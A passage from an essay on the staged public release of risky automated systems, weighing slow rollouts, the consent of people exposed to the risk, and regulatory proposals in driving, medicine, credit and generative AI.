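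However, the smaller release takes more than a year to find the fault, even if doctors report every case. Going slowly helps much less when reporting is poor. If doctors report one case in ten, finding the fault takes almost ten years. A company that ran a one-year pilot would then have a 59% chance of receiving no reports, and might conclude that the program was ready for wide release.

Waiting for more evidence before any release can also do harm. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most of their scenarios. This result depends on the assumptions that the cars are already safer on average and that they improve with use. Waymo's record supports the first assumption for injuries on surface streets but provides little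 evidence about freeways.

The main objection is that the people exposed to the risk did not agree to it. Patients in a clinical trial normally give consent and can leave, and an independent committee can often end the trial early. A pedestrian near a robotaxi has no such choice, and neither does a loan applicant or someone whose opponent in court cites an invented case. The company decides how fast to expand and collects the resulting revenue. Residents of the first few cities bear most of the early risk, while people elsewhere benefit from what the company learns.

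Generative AI arguably reached the public with less preparation than other risky technologies. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who contrasts generative AI with drones, which had 30 years of military research and development. She argues that AI developers skipped testing in increasingly realistic conditions and so missed the chance to learn from early failures. Carchidi adds that organizations now have to rearrange their work around limitations that nobody understands well. He acknowledges that language models have mostly been used in lower-stakes work, which has limited the harm.

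People harmed by human drivers or slow diagnoses did not consent either, so lack of consent alone does not rule out gradual release. It does strengthen the case for having someone other than the company set the pace. This is easiest in driving, where a crash is usually obvious at once and a state such as California can restrict the cars within days. In medicine and credit, a missed cancer or an unfair refusal may stay hidden for years, so a regulator could watch a staged release and see nothing wrong at any stage.

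Lee and colleagues propose that some FDA clearances lapse after a limited time unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. It would then be up to the manufacturer, instead of patients and doctors, to find out whether the device works. The FDA would still have to be willing to let a clearance lapse after hospitals had come to depend on the device.
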